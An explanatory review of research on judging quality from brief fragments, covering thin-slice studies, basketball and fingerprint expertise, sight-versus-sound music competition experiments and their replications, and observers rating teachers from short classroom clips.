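# How well novices and experts judge quality from brief or partial evidence

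## What it means to judge quality from a fragment

Judging from a fragment means judging a whole performance or piece of work after seeing or hearing only a small part of it. In a simple example, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues tested how early people can tell whether a basketball free throw will go in (*Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, 2008). Ten players from Italy's professional league, five coaches, five sports journalists and ten students who did not play watched film of a man shooting free throws, according to Scientific American (2008). The players predicted two thirds of the shots correctly. Begley, in *Brainy Empathy on the Basketball Court*, reports 44% for the coaches and journalists and 40% for the students. The players were already more accurate than the others before the ball left the shooter's hands, which suggests that they were reading his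 body and not the flight of the ball.

Here, a novice, or layperson, is someone without training in the field, and an expert is someone with professional training or long practice in it. Researchers define the two groups differently. The coaches and journalists had watched about as much basketball as the players had, but that experience helped them little on this task.

People judge quality from a fragment when they lack the time or access to go through the whole. They may be judging musicians at a competition, surgeons under assessment, a novel from one page, or a long report by an AI system from a few paragraphs. The main questions in each case are how much worse untrained people do than experts and when the gap narrows.

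### Thin slices and the length of the fragment

Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge others from brief evidence. They usually film someone, show strangers a short excerpt, called a thin slice, and compare the strangers' ratings with an outside standard, called the criterion. Slices have no fixed maximum length, but *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* (Murphy and Hall, 2021) puts the typical slice at under five minutes, and many last only seconds.

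The term "thin slices" comes from Ambady and Rosenthal's (1992) *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, a meta-analysis, or study that pools the results of earlier ones. It covered 44 studies in which viewers saw at most five minutes of a person's behaviour and tried to predict something else about that person, such as whether they were lying or how a supervisor rated their work as a therapist. Across 38 independent results, the average correlation between the viewers' judgements and what they were trying to predict was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is high for social psychology. Much longer assessments, with interviews and batteries of tests, had reached a median correlation of 0.31 for similar predictions. The length of the clips didn't seem to matter, since judgements from clips of under half a minute were as accurate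 as those from clips of four or five minutes. All the judges were untrained, so the meta-analysis provides no evidence about how experts would have done.

The finding that accuracy does not depend on clip length has not held up well. It rests on a comparison between studies that also differed in many other ways, and researchers often choose the length to suit the task. Murphy and Hall mention a test of sensitivity to nonverbal behaviour whose developers cut the clips from five seconds to two to get the difficulty right. If researchers use short clips for easy judgements and long clips for hard ones, accuracy will look similar across studies even if every judge would do better with a longer clip.

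*A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions* (Carney, Colvin and Hall, 2007) reports an experiment that varied how long judges watched. The researchers filmed students getting to know a stranger for five minutes, and 334 other people each rated ten of the students on mood, personality and intelligence. The criteria were questionnaires from the student, friends and parents, trained coders' records of behaviour, and a short intelligence test. The average judge's correlation with the criterion rose from 0.17 after 5 seconds to 0.25 after 20, 0.26 after 45, 0.28 after 60 and 0.31 after the full five minutes. More than half of this gain came within the first 20 seconds. The increase from one minute to five was not statistically significant, but only 24 judges saw the full conversation, so that comparison is weak.

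The effect of clip length varied widely by trait. Accuracy for extraversion rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with longer clips, while accuracy for intelligence stayed between 0.20 and 0.24 at every length. Accuracy also depended on which part of the conversation the clip came from. For intelligence, it was 0.11 when judges saw part of the first minute and 0.30 when they saw part of the third, perhaps because strangers spend the first minute on awkward pleasantries that vary little from person to person.

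Other results in Murphy and Hall's review support the same conclusion but don't establish a general rule. People judged personality better from half an hour of video than from five to ten minutes, but no better after three hours of acquaintance than after fifty minutes. Three-minute clips of deaf children playing with their mothers misrepresented the eighteen-minute sessions they came from. Murphy and Hall knew of only one study of length that used written text. Its readers judged students' personalities from portions of a two-page personal narrative, and longer portions improved their judgements of three of the five traits. But they judged neuroticism better from every opening portion than from the complete text, because the last fifth was of no use to them.

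Most of this research is about what people are like rather than how well they do something. *Half a Minute* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1993), which used clips of teachers, is one exception.

### Why a judge may fail

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes how such judgements work. A judge can't see quality directly, so they infer it from cues, which are observable features such as the angle of a shooter's wrist, the steadiness of a surgeon's hands or the spelling mistakes on a page. Each cue is linked to quality by how closely it goes with good work, and to the judgement by how heavily the judge relies on it. People judge well when they rely most on the cues that go most closely with quality. Researchers can measure both links as correlations, but only for cues they thought to record. Murphy and Hall note that in some studies, judges were accurate but none of the recorded cues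 explained how.

A judge can fail because the fragment contains no useful cue. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results on basketball players' action*, gave another free-throw test to 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 non-athletes. They stopped the film during the shooting movement, or when the ball was rising, at its highest point, or falling. Both groups of players beat the non-athletes only when the ball was falling. This is hard to reconcile with the Italian result. League professionals may pick up something that college players do not, or the films may have differed. But the earlier footage held too little information for the college players' training to help.

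The fragment may also hold all the information a judge needs, in a form that only trained people can read. The clearest evidence comes from fingerprint examiners, who decide whether a print from a crime scene and a suspect's print came from the same finger. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) gave this task to 13 court-practising examiners, with 13.5 years of experience on average, and to 30 undergraduates with none. They covered the prints in visual noise, up to the level at which three examiners thought too little detail remained for an identification. The experts still got 87.2% of the pairs right, and the novices 71.9%. The noise hid the small ridge features that examiners learn to compare one by one, so the experts must have relied on something else. Thompson and Tangen think it was fast recognition, built up from the many prints examiners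 have seen.

In another of their experiments, 20 experts and 20 novices saw each pair of fingerprints for either 2 seconds or 60. Overall, the experts scored 86.7% and the novices 64.3%. The longer view added 19.5 percentage points for experts and 6.8 for novices, so their two-second scores were roughly 77% and 61%. At two seconds the experts still led by about 16 points, down from about 29 at 60 seconds, although most of them had complained that nobody could match prints accurately in so short a time.

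The gap between experts and novices can narrow because experts get worse. In an extreme case, a memory test, people studied 50 single fingerprints and, five minutes later, had to say which fingers they had seen before. Experts scored 54.2% and novices 52.4%, both close to guessing, so the similar scores don't show that novices judged well. The gap can also be small because untrained people do well, as when the cue is obvious to everyone. Extraversion nearly is after a minute of conversation.

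Matching fingerprints differs from judging quality because the experimenter knows whether two prints come from the same finger. There is no such answer for the quality of a sonata or research paper. In both tasks, though, experts can sometimes learn a lot from a fragment that they themselves consider too poor to use.

A fragment is most troublesome when it contains a striking cue that suggests the wrong answer. Thompson and Tangen took some of their non-matching fingerprint pairs from a police database search for the closest look-alikes. When people saw the two prints one after the other, five seconds apart, experts correctly judged about 81.6% of the look-alikes and novices about 45.5%, which is worse than guessing. The novices seem to have mistaken strong resemblance for a match. Part of the difference is caution, since the experts answered "different" on most trials and recognised only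 54.2% of the true matches, against 61.5% for the novices. Even so, the novices said "same" almost as often to look-alikes as to true matches.

### Scoring a judgement

A raw percentage means little until one knows what guessing would have earned. Sixty per cent is a poor score with two possible answers and a decent one with three. The usual correction is

(p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the share of right answers and c is the chance level. The formula follows from a simple picture in which the judge knows the answer in some share of cases and guesses blindly in the rest. Sixty per cent correct then corresponds to real knowledge in 20% of cases with two options (c = 1/2) and in 40% with three (c = 1/3). A score at chance level becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

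The corrected score depends on the baseline chosen for c. In the experiment with noisy prints, two thirds of the pairs were non-matches, so a person who always answered "no match" would have scored 67%. With a baseline of 50%, the corrected scores are 0.74 for experts and 0.44 for novices. With a baseline of 67%, they fall to 0.62 and 0.16, because the novices' raw score of 71.9% was only about five percentage points better than always answering "no match". At two seconds, the novices scored below the 67% baseline, which makes their corrected score negative. A negative score can result from a misleading cue or from giving one answer too often.

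Ratings on a scale are assessed by their reliability and validity. Reliability is how far judges agree with each other, or with themselves on a second rating. Validity is how far their judgements match the quality they are trying to measure. Reliable ratings can easily be invalid. For example, a panel that marked essays by the neatness of the handwriting could agree almost perfectly without assessing the arguments. Low reliability, however, limits validity. Under the standard assumptions of test theory, ratings with reliability r cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of r, so a single rater with a reliability of 0.2 can reach a validity of at most about 0.45.

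Measuring the validity of a judgement requires a criterion, and most skilled work has no good one. Ambady and Rosenthal noted in 1992 that most of the criteria available in social and clinical psychology are themselves somebody's judgement. They excluded self-reports but accepted supervisors' ratings of therapists and students' ratings of teachers, because institutions use those ratings to decide careers. That is a sensible reason, but a rating can affect careers without being accurate. Similarly, in Tsay's experiments on music competitions, the correct answer is whoever the jury chose, so an audience swayed by the same irrelevant cue as the jury will look accurate. When the criterion is the verdict of experts, novices who disagree with it are counted as wrong, so some of the experts' advantage comes from how accuracy is defined. Murphy and Hall list the effect of the criterion on measured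 accuracy among the questions that nobody has explored.

### Strength in numbers, and its limits

Researchers who work with laypeople often average the ratings of many of them. Averaging makes ratings more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the amount. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k such raters has reliability

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

A cheap crowd can easily have a higher combined reliability than a small panel of experts. Suppose that crowd workers, untrained people whom researchers recruit in numbers, usually online, each have a reliability of only 0.2. Thirty of them have a combined reliability of 6/6.8, or about 0.88. Two experts with a reliability of 0.6 each have a combined reliability of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. Twelve crowd workers would equal the two experts.

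The catch lies in what the formula counts as signal. One can write any rating as a sum:

rating = quality + shared error + individual noise

Individual noise comes from lapses of attention, bad moods and personal tastes. It differs from rater to rater, so it tends to cancel out, and averaging k people's ratings cuts its variance to 1/k. Shared error is the same for everyone, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If all the raters give extra marks to long, fluent work, the average of a thousand of them will be inflated just as much. The Spearman-Brown formula can't detect this because it measures only agreement, and people who make the same mistake agree with each other. Suppose that half of the variance the crowd workers have in common is real quality and the other half is error unrelated to quality. One worker's ratings then correlate 0.32 with quality, and the average of thirty workers' ratings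 correlates 0.66. Adding more workers would bring the reliability of the average close to 1, but its correlation with quality would never exceed 0.71.

How a study averages its judgments also affects what its accuracy figure means. Carney and colleagues scored each judge separately and then averaged the scores, which gave 0.25 overall. Ambady and Rosenthal's 0.39 measures the accuracy of a group's pooled judgments, with a median of 37 judges per study, so a single viewer of the same clips would have done worse.

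Fingerprint comparison tests this on a task with known answers. In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020) showed 36 professional examiners and 36 novices 48 pairs of fingerprints, half of them matches and half look-alikes, mostly for 20 seconds a pair. Individually, experts and novices both recognised 71% of the true matches, but experts wrongly called the look-alikes a match 8.5% of the time, compared with 50% for novices. The researchers then drew thousands of random groups of 3 to 35 people and took each group's majority answer.

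Voting nearly eliminated the experts' false matches. Groups of novices got better at recognising true matches, by up to 19 percentage points, but their rate of false matches stayed at about 50% even in groups of 35. This is unsurprising, because a large group gives the answer that most of its members would give alone. It will almost always misjudge a pair if more than half of novices would, and almost never if fewer would. On a handful of trials without a time limit, single novices called 60% of the look-alikes a match. For groups of three the rate rose to 71%, according to Tangen, Kent and Searston's *Correction* (2023), while for groups of three experts it fell from 2.8% to zero.

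## Music competitions judged from a few seconds

Studies of how well people judge musicians from a few seconds usually measure accuracy against a competition jury's verdict. The best-known experiments are by Chia-Jung Tsay of University College London. In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), Tsay took a six-second clip of each of the top three finalists in ten international classical competitions, most of them for piano, and asked participants to guess who had won. Some participants watched silent video, some heard only the sound, and some had both. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

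### Sight against sound

People picked the winners most accurately from silent video. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) lists the figures for all seven of Tsay's experiments. In one, 185 people with little or no experience of classical music picked the winner 46.4% of the time from silent video, 28.8% from sound and 35.4% from both together. In another, 103 professional musicians scored 47.0%, 25.7% and 29.5%, so training made almost no difference with silent video and didn't help with sound.

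In a separate experiment, Tsay let 106 novices choose between sound alone, silent video, and video with sound. Tsay offered them a bonus for correct guesses, but a smaller one if they chose video with sound. Of the novices, 58.5% chose sound alone and 27.4% chose video with sound, which leaves about 14% for silent video.

A score of 46.4% is clearly better than chance, but it isn't good. Viewers would get about that score if they could tell who had won in one trial in five and guessed in the rest.

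The scores for sound were below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. When 35 professionals judged the same players in both formats, they scored 46.6% with silent video and 20.5% with sound alone. After the correction, these scores are 0.20 and −0.19, so sound led the professionals away from the winner about as strongly as video led them towards the winner. Something audible in the clips must have been associated with losing. One likely reason is that the finalists didn't always play the same music. A listener who compares six quiet seconds of one composition with six intense seconds of another may be choosing between the compositions rather than the performances.

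Tsay also tried to find out which visual cues people used. She reduced the films to moving outlines, which hid faces and clothes, and 89 viewers still picked the winner 48.8% of the time. She then asked 262 people which of the three players was the most passionate, confident or creative, among other qualities. With silent video, the player they chose as most passionate was the actual winner 59.6% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the player they chose as most confident. People's choices of the most passionate player thus matched the jury's decision more often than direct guesses about the winner did.

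### Ensembles and orchestras

Tsay (2014), in *The vision heuristic*, repeated the test with eight sets of three finalists from chamber group competitions. In three experiments, novices who saw silent video of the whole group identified the winner 46.4%, 47.8% and 55.3% of the time, but they did no better than chance with sound. When novices saw silent video of only the leader, such as the first violinist of a string quartet, they identified the winner between 41% and 44% of the time. When they saw only another member, they did so 33.4% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Pipa (2014), in *World-class orchestras judged by sight not sound*, quotes Tsay's remark that the sight of a single musician was enough, but this was true only when that musician was the leader.

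Professionals did worse than novices on these clips. Among 193 professional musicians, those who saw the whole group scored 40.1%, and those who saw only the leader scored 35.8%, which was not reliably above chance.

In one of the 2014 experiments, which didn't involve a competition, Tsay paired six-second clips of orchestras ranked among the world's top ten, including the Berlin and Vienna Philharmonics, with matched clips of regional or university orchestras. The 172 participants had to pick the top orchestra in each pair, so chance was 50%. They scored 64.3% with silent video, 60.6% with video and sound, and 53.0% with sound alone, which was not significantly better than chance.

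The result for sound is hard to attribute to the performers being nearly equal, since a top-ten orchestra should play considerably better than a university one. The result for silent video is easier to doubt, because famous orchestras may have better halls and camera crews and more expensive clothes, and a viewer could notice any of these without learning anything about the playing.

### The replications

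Tsay reused the same few clips, so her repetitions could not show whether the effect would hold for other performances. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, first ran nine of her ten original sets with 375 people. The pattern held, but the effect was much smaller. Participants picked the winner 38.7% of the time from silent video, 29.7% from sound and 36.4% from both. After correction for guessing, the score for silent video was 0.08, compared with 0.20 in Tsay's work, which corresponds to real knowledge in about one trial in twelve.

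Mehr and colleagues then cut new clips, some from the same performers and some from the same competitions, and showed only the winner and the runner-up. Accuracy was 51.1% with silent video, 44.6% with sound alone, and 42.6% with both, where chance was 50%. They called this a failed replication because viewers could no longer identify winners from silent video.

Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*. They compared the two formats with each other rather than with chance, and found that people still judged significantly better from silent video than from sound. Both analyses are right, but they answer different questions. People did better with silent video only because sound misled them; the video itself gave them almost no useful information. The comparison with chance matters more for knowing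 how well people judge from a fragment.

In their third experiment, Mehr and colleagues made the task easier by pairing winners with players who, according to their paper, had gone out in earlier rounds. The result reversed, with the 150 participants scoring 68.4% with sound only, 63.6% with sound and video, and 45.2% with silent video. An earlier undergraduate thesis, Scannell's *Sound Judgment* (2014), tested students on pairs of performances from five piano competitions. When the clips lasted six seconds, students beat chance only with sound. Another group, who got 60 seconds of the same performances, did no better than chance in any format. The groups were too small to show that longer clips reduce accuracy, but the extra time brought no visible benefit.

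In *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, Wilbiks and Yi (2022) retested the chamber-group finding as part of SCORE, a large project that tests published findings. Their 96 novices scored 35.0% on Tsay's own clips. A Bayesian analysis, which compares two hypotheses, favoured guessing by a factor of 4.7. Wilbiks and Yi write in the abstract that novices failed with sound alone, silent video, and video with sound. According to the methods section, however, the novices saw only silent video, so the experiment didn't test how well they judge from sound.

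Chiba and colleagues had reviewers approve their hypotheses and methods before they collected data. They presented 155 Japanese participants with pairs of pianists and pairs of players of the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk lute. Half the pairs matched the winner with the runner-up, and the other half matched the winner with a lower-placed player. Participants judged closely ranked pianists more accurately from silent video than from sound, but judged shamisen players who were far apart in rank more accurately from sound. In the other two cases, accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the formats. For both instruments, accuracy with sound was higher relative to silent video when the gap in rank was wide.

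The next two studies controlled what people saw and heard more strictly. *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators' musical experience and auditory-visual integration* (Samma, Honda and Fujii, 2025) used sets of three Japanese high-school brass bands, one of which had qualified for the national competition. The bands in each set played the same passage of the same piece and were filmed from similar angles. The 301 participants identified the qualifier 40.9% of the time with silent video, 35.6% with sound alone and 35.5% with both. Only the silent-video result was significantly above chance, and the three formats did not differ significantly.

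Vogt and colleagues did the same for solo violinists. They found four competitions in which the eventual winner and two other semi-finalists had played the same music before similarly placed cameras, and they cut clips of 16 to 25 seconds, each containing a complete musical phrase or motif. Their 104 participants scored 50.5% with silent video, 35.1% with sound and 38.0% with both. The effect was as large as in Tsay's first experiments, although Mehr and colleagues had predicted that it would disappear once researchers matched the clips this way.

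The table puts most of these results on one scale by correcting them for guessing, so that zero is chance.

| Study and task | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, novices, three soloists | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Tsay, professionals, three soloists | 0.21 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Tsay, two orchestras | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mehr and colleagues, original clips | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
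| Mehr and colleagues, winner and runner-up | 0.02 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and lower-placed player | −0.10 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Wilbiks and Yi, three chamber groups | 0.03 | not tested | not tested |
| Samma and colleagues, three brass bands | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Vogt and colleagues, three violinists | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

### Why the results differ

All of these experiments used many people and very few performances. Tsay used ten sets of soloists and eight of chamber groups, Mehr's third experiment used five pairs, and Vogt and colleagues used four sets. Replacing a set in which nobody picks the winner with one in which everyone does would raise average accuracy by 10 percentage points if there were ten sets, and by 25 if there were four. Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this problem, because they all judge the same clips. Mehr and colleagues found consistent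 effects across the sets they used, but that can't show what a different selection would have produced.

In Chiba's experiment, the results for individual pairs could depend heavily on a single clip. For one pair of pianists, people scored below chance with silent video but did much better with sound. The winner had made unusual facial expressions, which may have put viewers off. In one shamisen pair, a low-placed player's instrument had a striking tone, and listeners may have preferred it to the winner's subtler playing.

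Camera work and dress could have helped viewers in the original experiments. Mehr and colleagues found that Tsay's clips differed in whether they showed the player's hands and whether the camera moved, and that some players wore revealing clothes while their rivals dressed conservatively. The moving outlines remove most of the information about clothes, but they were made from the same footage, so they presumably kept the camera movements. Chiba and colleagues suggest that the shamisen films gave viewers less information because the players wore casual clothes, moved less and sat before a fixed camera.

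Yet the violin result shows that uneven filming can't be the whole explanation. The violin clips weren't perfectly matched, since at least one player in one set performed in a different room, but they were matched much more closely than Tsay's. Matching the music also seems to have removed the misleading cue in the sound. Listeners scored about 35% with both the brass bands and the violinists, and no longer fell below chance.

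The number of options matters too. Suppose that viewers can always spot the weakest of three players but can't tell the other two apart. They will be right half the time, well above the chance level of a third, although they know nothing about who should come first and who second. More generally, if they spot the weakest player in a share q of the sets and otherwise guess among all three, their accuracy is

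1/3 + q/6

Tsay's participants could have scored 46.4% by recognising the winner in a fifth of the sets and guessing in the rest, or by never recognising the winner but ruling out the weakest finalist in 78% of the sets and guessing among those left. Asking people to choose between only the winner and the runner-up removes this ambiguity. The switch to pairs may also explain part of the drop in Mehr's second experiment, but probably not all of it. Chiba and colleagues also used pairs, including some of Mehr's new clips, and their participants beat chance with silent video.

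The best-supported explanation is the size of the gap in quality between the performers. Untrained people can hear a large gap but not a small one, so when players are close in quality, they have only the visual cues to go on. This fits Chiba's results and the reversal in Mehr's third experiment. In youth competitions, where the standard varies more, Tsay herself found almost no difference between the formats, with 70% for silent video and 69% for sound in one test, and 56% and 53% in another.

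Some results do not fit this pattern. The gap between Tsay's orchestras was wide, but people could not tell them apart by sound. Chiba and colleagues reused the piano clips from Mehr's third experiment and found no advantage for sound. They also point out that three of the five supposedly weak pianists had finished third or reached the semi-final, whereas the weaker shamisen players had finished much lower, some of them outside the top twenty. "Wide gap" has therefore meant different things in different experiments, and nobody has varied the gap step by step while keeping everything else the same.

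None of this explains the result of Wilbiks and Yi, who used the same clips as Tsay. Their 35.0% is so far below her 46.4% that sampling error is not a convincing explanation, and her other two experiments with the whole group gave even higher figures. Wilbiks and Yi asked which group should win rather than which did win. That may have changed the answers, but people seem to treat the two questions much alike. In Vogt's experiment, the violinist people named as the winner from silent video was, 93% of the time, one they had given their highest rating. Both attempts to repeat Tsay's work with her own clips gave lower scores than hers, which often happens when an original result was partly luck. Silent video likely has a real effect with her clips, but that effect is probably closer to Mehr's one trial in twelve than to one in five.

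### What the jury's verdict measures

The juries in these competitions could see the players, so silent video could predict their verdicts for two reasons. What viewers see may reveal how well someone plays, or it may have influenced the jury in the same way. The psychologist Tom Stafford argued for the second explanation in The Conversation. He wrote that finalists at this level play almost equally well, so the jury struggles to separate them by ear and falls back on looks. In his view, people watching silent video match the jury because they share its bias.

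In a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *Do We See Good Music Better Than We Hear It?*, Tsay replies that musicians produce music through physical movement, especially when they have to coordinate with a group. A pianist's control of the keys or a quartet's timing may be partly visible. The results with moving outlines are compatible with this, and *Ancillary body movements in piano performance*, a review from 2026, treats them as evidence that movement matters more than static appearance. But movement can also impress a jury without improving the sound, for example when a pianist sways and looks passionate.

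An experiment could separate the two explanations by using the verdicts of a jury that had only listened as its correct answers. If silent video still predicted the winner, the video would have to contain information about the playing. None of the experiments here did this. The ranking of the orchestras doesn't separate the explanations either, because it reflects reputations built partly on live concerts. Tsay has remarked that the musicians who win blind auditions may not be those who win live rounds.

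Until someone runs that experiment, low scores with sound don't show that people can't judge playing, because a listener who correctly heard that the runner-up had played better would be marked wrong. The verdicts are also unstable. The Incidental Economist's *How we judge musical performances* quotes Tsay on the "relative lack of consensus" even among expert judges. If a second jury would often have picked a different winner, nobody could score close to 100%, however good their ear. Chiba and colleagues ask how well experts would do with complete performances, in picture and sound. Without that figure, we can't tell whether 46% is close to the best achievable score or far below it.

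The results for picture and sound together are puzzling under either explanation. This format is the closest to what the jury experienced, and it contains everything in the silent video. Yet in the experiments in the table, people who had both picked the winner from three players only about 30% to 38% of the time, which is close to chance. The most likely reason is that they gave most weight to the cue they believed in. In Chiba's experiment, 91% of answers rated sound as more important than sight. If a few seconds of sound reveal little about who won, or are misleading, people who rely on them will lose much of the benefit of the picture. In terms of Brunswik's lens model, people shifted weight from sight, which helped predict the verdict, to sound, which didn't.

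### Whether trained ears help

Most of the evidence suggests that musical training makes little difference to how well people identify winners. Tsay's professionals did about as well as her novices with soloists and somewhat worse with chamber groups. Mehr and colleagues gave participants a 20-minute test of how well they could tell short melodies and rhythms apart. Professional musicians score far higher on this test than other people, but participants' scores did not predict how well they identified winners in any format.

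These comparisons may have tested the wrong kind of expertise. According to Samma and colleagues, Tsay's professionals were orchestral musicians judging mostly pianists. Hearing small differences in melody is also a different skill from knowing what good piano playing sounds like. Similarly, the basketball journalists who could not predict free throws knew the game well, but not from the shooter's position.

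Samma and colleagues compared people who had played in brass bands (for eight years on average), other musicians, and people with no musical training. The groups differed mainly when participants had only one format to judge from.

| Participants | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass band players | 37.1% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Other musicians | 49.5% | 29.4% | 31.6% |
| Non-musicians | 43.2% | 35.7% | 37.9% |

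With sound only, the brass players beat chance and did significantly better than the other musicians. This is the best evidence that matching experience helps people judge by ear. (Vogt and colleagues summarise the brass players' results as no different from chance, which does not match Samma's own analysis.) But the advantage is small. Corrected for guessing, the brass players' 39.4% accuracy is 0.09, equivalent to knowing the answer in about one trial in eleven and guessing in the rest. They scored less than four percentage points higher than people with no training, and the difference was not statistically significant. Oddly, the other musicians did worse by ear than the non-musicians, which may be partly due to chance because those two groups had only 32 and 21 people.

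The violin study found a similar pattern, but its evidence is much weaker. Professional violinists and violists were better than people who had never played either instrument at picking winners from sound alone, but no better with silent video or with video and sound together. The same was true of people who rated their own listening abilities highly, given their general musical background. But the finding about professionals rests on only twelve judgements, because the sample included six professional string players and each judged two sets of violinists by sound. The analysis also tested several possible predictors in all three formats, with no prediction made in advance.

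## Classroom teaching seen for half a minute

In the music experiments, researchers could check people's judgements only against a jury's verdict. For teaching, they can use either the opinions of people who know the teacher, such as students or a principal, or the amount that pupils learn. Strangers who watch a short clip seem to be good judges by the first measure but, in some experiments, very poor judges by the second.

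### Predicting what students and principals think

For *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal used films of 13 graduate students teaching undergraduate classes at a private university. They took three silent ten-second clips from each class, one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end, all showing only the teacher. Nine untrained female undergraduates rated every clip on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence and competence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score per teacher. They compared these scores with the average ratings that the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester.

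The correlation between the ratings and the student evaluations was 0.76. Ratings of optimism (0.84) and confidence (0.82) predicted the evaluations best, and ratings of competence (0.56) and honesty (0.32) predicted them less well. The teachers' attractiveness explained little of the 0.76 correlation, which fell only to 0.74 after allowing for two other people's ratings of their looks from a still picture. Counts of particular movements predicted the evaluations less well than an overall impression did. Teachers who fidgeted with their hands got worse evaluations, but smiling made hardly any difference.

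The correlation of 0.76 is for the average of nine raters' scores. That average had a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.36 for one rater's overall score, so a single rater would have reached a correlation of roughly 0.5. The result is also imprecise because there were only 13 teachers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.92.

Ambady and Rosenthal repeated the experiment with 13 teachers at a private high school and eight new undergraduate raters. The raters' judgments had a correlation of 0.68 with the principal's ratings of the teachers' effectiveness on a five-point scale. The principal had given every teacher a 4 or a 5, so the raters were separating teachers she thought good from teachers she thought very good. Looking dominant correlated strongly with the university students' evaluations (0.79) but only weakly with the principal's ratings (0.27), which looking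 supportive predicted best (0.74). This difference may be due to chance, since there were so few teachers, or students and principals may want different qualities in a teacher.

In a third experiment, the researchers trimmed each ten-second clip to five seconds or two, so that raters saw a total of 15 or 6 seconds of each teacher. Eight new raters judged each version. For the university teachers, the correlation was 0.44 with 15 seconds and 0.71 with 6. For the school teachers, it was 0.47 and 0.31. The differences between clip lengths were not statistically significant, and Ambady and Rosenthal concluded that 6 seconds were about as good as 30. But 13 teachers are too few to show that. For the school teachers, the correlation fell from 0.68 with 30 seconds to 0.31 with 6. A real drop of that size would be a serious loss of accuracy, yet it could easily fail to reach significance in such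 a small sample.

### Predicting what pupils learn

Ambady and Rosenthal wrote that pupils' achievement, adjusted for their ability, might be the best criterion of good teaching but was very difficult to obtain. In *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one*, Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu (2011) used a criterion of this kind, the teacher's value-added score. This is the amount by which pupils' test results exceed or fall short of what their earlier results and backgrounds would predict. The researchers chose teachers with high and low scores, filmed them, and asked judges which were which.

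Maloney (2013), reviewing Strong's book *The Highly Qualified Teacher*, describes the experiments. In the first, 100 judges watched two-minute clips of seven primary-school teachers beginning a mathematics lesson. The judges came from ten groups, including teachers, school administrators, parents, schoolchildren and people with no connection to education. They did so badly that Strong suggested reversing their answers. According to Coe's *Classroom observation*, experienced teachers and head teachers scored below the 50% expected from guessing in both this experiment and the second. The schoolchildren were the most accurate group, though still not accurate. Strong and colleagues suspected that the children were guessing, which works better than relying on a misleading cue.

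The second and third experiments used 165 new judges and eight teachers from another district, whose value-added scores were further apart. In the third, judges trained in the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), a widely used observation instrument, watched full lessons and classified 50% of the teachers correctly.

In all three experiments the judges largely agreed with each other, so their ratings were reliable but not valid. They relied heavily on whether the pupils looked engaged, so they seem to have shared a cue. Coe points out that other signs observers take for learning, such as busy pupils, a calm classroom and correct answers, can all occur when nobody is learning anything. He also doubts that good teachers can necessarily recognise good teaching, because much of what they do in class has become automatic. The basketball players in the free-throw experiment did benefit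 from their own practice, but they were predicting where a ball would go a moment later, whereas a teacher's effect on test results takes months to appear.

Strong and colleagues concluded that judges, however experienced, cannot identify successful teachers. Seven or eight teachers are too few to support such a general claim. If all the judges agreed perfectly, an experiment with seven teachers would amount to seven coin tosses, which give fewer than four heads half the time. A score below 50% could therefore result from one or two teachers whose manner misled everybody.

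A larger test gave a less extreme result. Hill, Blazar and colleagues (2013), in *Examining High and Low Value-Added Mathematics Instruction*, selected 27 teachers from the bottom, middle and top fifths of the value-added rankings in three districts. Expert observers watched at least five complete lessons by each teacher, then met to predict which fifth the teacher belonged to. They were wrong about roughly half the teachers overall and about three quarters in one district. If they knew there were only three possible answers, guessing would have been right a third of the time, so their score corrected for guessing was about 0.25. These observers had seen hours of teaching, so the shortness of the clips can't be the only reason Strong's judges failed.

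Judges do poorly partly because the value-added scores they are checked against are unstable. Hill and colleagues report that a teacher's scores in consecutive years correlate at only 0.2 to 0.5. If the correlation is 0.4, even perfect ratings of a teacher's lasting ability would correlate at only about 0.63 with a single year's score. This explanation is weaker for Strong's judges, because the teachers they saw had scored consistently high or low for three years.

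### Liking a teacher and learning from one

Ambady and Rosenthal defended student evaluations partly by arguing that they correlate with how much students learn. The best evidence on this comes from large university courses in which several teachers teach the same material to separate groups, who all take the same exam. Researchers can then check whether the groups with higher-rated teachers get better marks.

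Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez pooled 97 such studies in a 2017 meta-analysis, which Inglis (2019) reproduces in *Evidence in Education*. The average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.30 in studies that did not adjust for students' prior knowledge or ability, and 0.12 in studies that did. Small studies tended to report larger correlations, which is often a sign that some small studies with weak results were never published. Estimates corrected for this ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 for all the studies, and from −0.06 to 0.08 for those that adjusted for prior knowledge or ability. The correlations in the three largest studies, which had 85 to 190 groups each, were −0.09, −0.26 and 0.04, averaged across all the rating questions.

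So the undergraduates who watched silent clips may have been very good at predicting a rating that has almost nothing to do with learning. If their judgments were related to learning only through what students like, a correlation of 0.76 between their judgments and evaluations, and of 0.1 between evaluations and learning, would imply a correlation of about 0.08 between their judgments and learning.

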